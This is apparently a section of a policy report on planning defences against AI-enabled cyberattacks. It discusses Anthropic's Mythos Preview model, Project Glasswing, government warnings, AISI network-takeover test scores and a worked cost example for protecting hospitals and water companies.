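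The bill that New York legislators passed in 2025 would have gone further, forbidding developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Amodei, whose company supported both laws and a similar one in Illinois, describes all three as transparency legislation and now says that transparency is no longer enough. His June proposal suggests a way to combine the two kinds of trigger. A compute threshold, which is a crude signal, would trigger only the less drastic step of compulsory tests, and the government could then block the model based on the results.

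The US government has already interrupted access to AI models without any such law. Anthropic cut off access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of export restrictions, and restored it on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the restrictions. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they don't give developers a safety threshold to prepare for or a list of safeguards that would end the restriction.

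President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It relies on the companies to regulate themselves, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. Altman has suggested that a discussion of perplexity could further the Accord's aim of common safety standards. The six companies could agree on a first limit in that discussion without waiting for Congress, but they do not include Microsoft, the only other company to have published a comparable score, or any Chinese developer.

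## Plans for governments and defenders outside the AI companies

A limit on developers protects a hospital only while every developer follows it. The hospital can also protect itself by fixing flaws in its software before an attacker uses them. Governments can help by getting defenders early access to new models, lending them staff and warning the public. In April 2026 Anthropic gave governments reason to do all three at once when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release.

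### Who knew, and when

Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026), the company briefed senior US government officials on what the model could do before anyone outside the company received it. The officials included staff of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect infrastructure such as banks and power plants. The public had a hint in March, when Fortune reported that Anthropic was testing the model and shares in cybersecurity firms fell, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026).

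On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so they could find and fix their own flaws before other developers had anything similar. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the biggest American banks to the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that they gave short notice and that many of the bankers were already in Washington for another meeting. Five chief executives came, but JPMorgan's could not attend.

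The Bank of Canada discussed the model with the country's main lenders on 10 April. On 15 April two British ministers published an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore issued its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026). A week later Ofcom, the British communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services. New Zealand published guidance on 23 April. JPMorgan had access to the model eight days before small British manufacturers got the ministers' letter about it.

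### How good was the warning?

The UK's AI Security Institute had been building hacking tests since 2023, so it could check Anthropic's claim within about a week. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes one test, a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

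The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

British authorities differed in how they described this result. Kendall and Jarvis called the model "substantially" more capable at attack than any the institute had assessed, while Ofcom said "incrementally". The security expert Bruce Schneier warned against overstating the immediate threat, since people had raised similar alarms about earlier tools, according to The Record.

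Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) later compiled the public evidence and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. The gain in finding flaws was less clear, because Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search. In curl, a heavily audited code library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The warning about exploits was sound, but nobody had agreed beforehand how large a jump should lead a bank or a hospital to act.

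### The weeks after

By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Epoch AI counted 142% more serious published flaws across 21 large organisations in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. Anthropic now considered checking, disclosing and fixing the flaws to be the bottleneck. On 2 June it began extending the project to about 150 more organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare, sectors the first group had largely left out.

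The banks at the Treasury meeting were warned but not told what to do. In Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, writes that the meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement. He argues that if hackers later break into one of the banks, shareholders or regulators could claim that its board ignored a warning from the country's two most senior financial officials, and neither side could show what the officials had said.

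In London, a standing group that the Bank of England convenes met on 22 April and concluded that the financial industry was "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). One meeting is thin evidence for that, and the banks in the group were partly judging themselves. On 15 May the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank and the Treasury warned firms that current models could already outdo a skilled human hacker. Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) points out that their statement added no new requirements.

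CISA had the hardest time. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that two weeks after the announcement, the agency still had no access to the model, although the National Security Agency was using it. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, and President Trump had proposed cutting its budget by up to $707 million. It got full access only in June, about two months after the announcement, and the White House still had not set clear rules for using the model, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

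None of these accounts points to a plan written in advance that the announcement triggered. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework has no threshold for hacking, so the company's decision to hold the model back also seems to have been discretionary. Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, said the company would wait until officials had "figured everything out", which is too vague to serve as a stand-down rule.

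Governments had already prepared the British tests and the standing groups of banks and regulators in Canada and Britain, but they had not agreed on a warning level at which anyone had to act. The improvised response still helped Glasswing's partners a great deal, though it helped organisations that were not on Anthropic's list the least.

### What the existing plans contain

| Arrangement | Trigger | Action | Who acts | Money |
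|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's directive of 10 June | A flaw falls in the most dangerous tier | Fix it within three days and check for intruders | US federal agencies | Existing budgets |
| Executive Order 14409, signed 2 June | A developer prepares to share a "covered" model | Early access for the government; a clearinghouse for finding and patching flaws | Treasury leads the clearinghouse; companies take part if they wish | Existing budgets |
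| Canada's financial resiliency group | A system-wide incident, once the group is active | Coordinate the response | Bank of Canada and members | None in its mandate |
| Shah's proposed guidance | Conditions that make a meeting likely | Meet, write a summary, inform boards | Regulators, CISA and firms | None |
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic's judgement | Give defenders the model | Anthropic and partners | Up to $100 million in credits, plus grants |

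Only Congress can appropriate new money, so neither an executive order nor a CISA directive can provide it. The one large sum in the table came from Anthropic, which also committed millions of dollars to groups that secure open-source software, according to ExecutiveGov.

CISA's directive is the closest to a full trigger-action plan. It ranks each flaw by whether the system is exposed, whether attackers are known to use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much damage it allows. It cut the deadline for fixing the worst flaws from 14 days to three and lets agencies put off fixing lesser ones (TechTarget's *What CISA's new remediation directive means for CISOs*). CISA linked the change partly to AI (Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*).

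The directive has the same weakness as the pandemic bonds, because its trigger depends on harm already on record. The catalogue behind it lists flaws that attackers have already exploited, so the first victims get no lead time. The directive also binds only federal agencies, although CISA encourages others to copy it. A commentary for contractors, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, adds that a three-day deadline assumes a fix already exists.

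The executive order could provide earlier notice. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains that the government gets up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. With a month's head start, CISA might not have had to wait. But the power companies and hospitals among those partners would get the model later, and some of the agencies that could use it attack foreign networks as well as defend American ones. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as beneficiaries of wider access to security tools.

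Shah wants regulators to state when they will call a meeting like the one in April. The conditions would be a credible assessment that a model's hacking ability is well beyond what came before, evidence that the model can hack software the firms use, and a finding that the usual channels are inadequate. However, meeting these conditions would not oblige regulators to act. Firms would have to give the board's risk committee a written summary and document their response, which would settle most of the legal uncertainty without requiring anyone to fix a flaw.

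Exercises are the rarest part of these plans. The Canadian group runs regular crisis simulations, according to the Bank of Canada's *Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group*, and Kendall and Jarvis urged companies to rehearse their response to a serious attack. Canada's finance minister called Mythos a "test case" for governments, as Lord (2026) reported, and in practice it was the first test of who would get access to such a model. A tabletop exercise in March could have shown within an afternoon that CISA had no agreed way to obtain Mythos.

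### A plan worked through

Suppose a country has 300 hospitals and water companies with small IT departments, and its government wants to improve their security before criminals can use a model as capable as Mythos Preview. The costs and staff numbers below are invented.

The trigger is a result on The Last Ones, measured by the AI Security Institute. A threshold of three complete takeovers in ten attempts, the score that Mythos Preview achieved, would often miss a model that succeeds 30% of the time. With so few attempts, such a model would score two or fewer in about 38% of tests. A threshold of one takeover in ten attempts would catch that model 97% of the time, but a model that succeeds only 5% of the time would also trigger the plan in about 40% of tests.

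The institute would also have to repeat the test. The AI Security Institute reported that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview took over the network in six of ten attempts and finished a second simulation that the April version could not. If the institute had tested each model only once, when it was announced, it would have missed the change.

When the trigger is met, the duty officer at the national cyber agency calls out 100 engineers from firms already under contract, without asking a minister. They visit the organisations in an agreed order to install updates, test backups and restrict who can log in to what. If each visit takes one engineer 20 working days, the job takes 6,000 working days, or 12 weeks for the team. At $1,000 a day it costs $6 million, which the government has already set aside. A separate agreement gives the agency access to the model on the day of the trigger.

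Suppose a wave of attacks would cost these organisations $200 million and the visits would prevent a quarter of that loss. Acting is then worthwhile under the cost-loss rule if the chance of such a wave is above 6/(0.25 × 200), or 12%.

| Part | What planners can write today | What they cannot know yet |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One takeover in ten attempts, in a named test | Whether that score means danger to a well-defended network |
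| Action | The contracts, the tasks and the order of visits | Which flaws the model will find, and whether a fix will exist |
| Access to the model | A signed agreement with each developer | Whether a dispute or an export order will cut it off |
| Time needed | One week to assemble and 12 to work | When attackers will have an equivalent model |
| Stand-down rule | The team disbands after the last visit | How often it will have to return |

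The stand-down rule depends on finishing the work. Attackers who gain a capability are likely to keep it, so the danger won't recede like a flood.

The date of public access is the hardest gap to fill. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, which would leave the engineers at least three months to spare. But the institute's May report also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, launched that spring, took over the network in three of ten attempts. By the plan's measure, a rival had matched Mythos Preview's first result within weeks. Six weeks after the trigger, the engineers would have finished about 125 of the 300 visits.

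A launched model may refuse to help with an attack, so six weeks is a pessimistic figure. But Australia's cyber agency warned that it was no longer safe to assume attackers lag the best models by many months, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. The planners can't remove this uncertainty, but they can start with the most exposed hospitals, so that the most important work is done if an attack comes early.

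A public alert needs more care here than in a flood, because an alert that describes a flaw before a fix exists also informs attackers. The public part of the plan could list basic precautions and leave the details to the engineers.

### Defences that need no trigger

The same arithmetic can justify acting without waiting for a trigger. The engineers' work would also stop some attacks by criminals who have no advanced AI. If that saves the hospitals $4 million, the net cost of the visits is $2 million and the threshold falls from 12% to 4%. If it saves $6 million, the threshold is zero and the government should send the engineers now.

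British officials took roughly this view. Kendall and Jarvis told companies that the same steps, such as updating software and keeping backups, protect against both AI-driven and traditional attacks. The National Cyber Security Centre told all organisations to prepare at once for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI tools expose old flaws, Computer Weekly reported. The centre recommended installing updates by default, except on safety-critical systems, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*.

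The argument also applies to biological weapons. A company that makes synthetic DNA to order can compare each order with the genes of known pathogens. If this check is cheap, it makes little sense to delay it until a test shows that an AI model can guide a novice in making such a weapon.

Standing defences also avoid much of the "evidence dilemma" described in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for proof. Tested backups, for example, make a hospital better off whichever forecast about AI turns out to be right.

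This advice is old, and many organisations have not followed it. Tenable, a security company, cites a Verizon report that the share of known exploited flaws fully fixed by organisations fell from 38% to 26% in 2025. CISA's earlier directive, from 2021, set deadlines for fixing such flaws but did not penalise agencies that missed them (SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*). Organisations can easily put off a measure that is worth taking at any time, and a trigger at least sets a date for it.

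Some protective measures are also too expensive or disruptive to keep up all year. A hospital can't safely install every update within three days, because a faulty one may disable equipment that patients depend on. A government can't indefinitely keep 100 engineers on standby or ask a water company to run its pumps by hand. These measures need a trigger, with the money and authority arranged beforehand.
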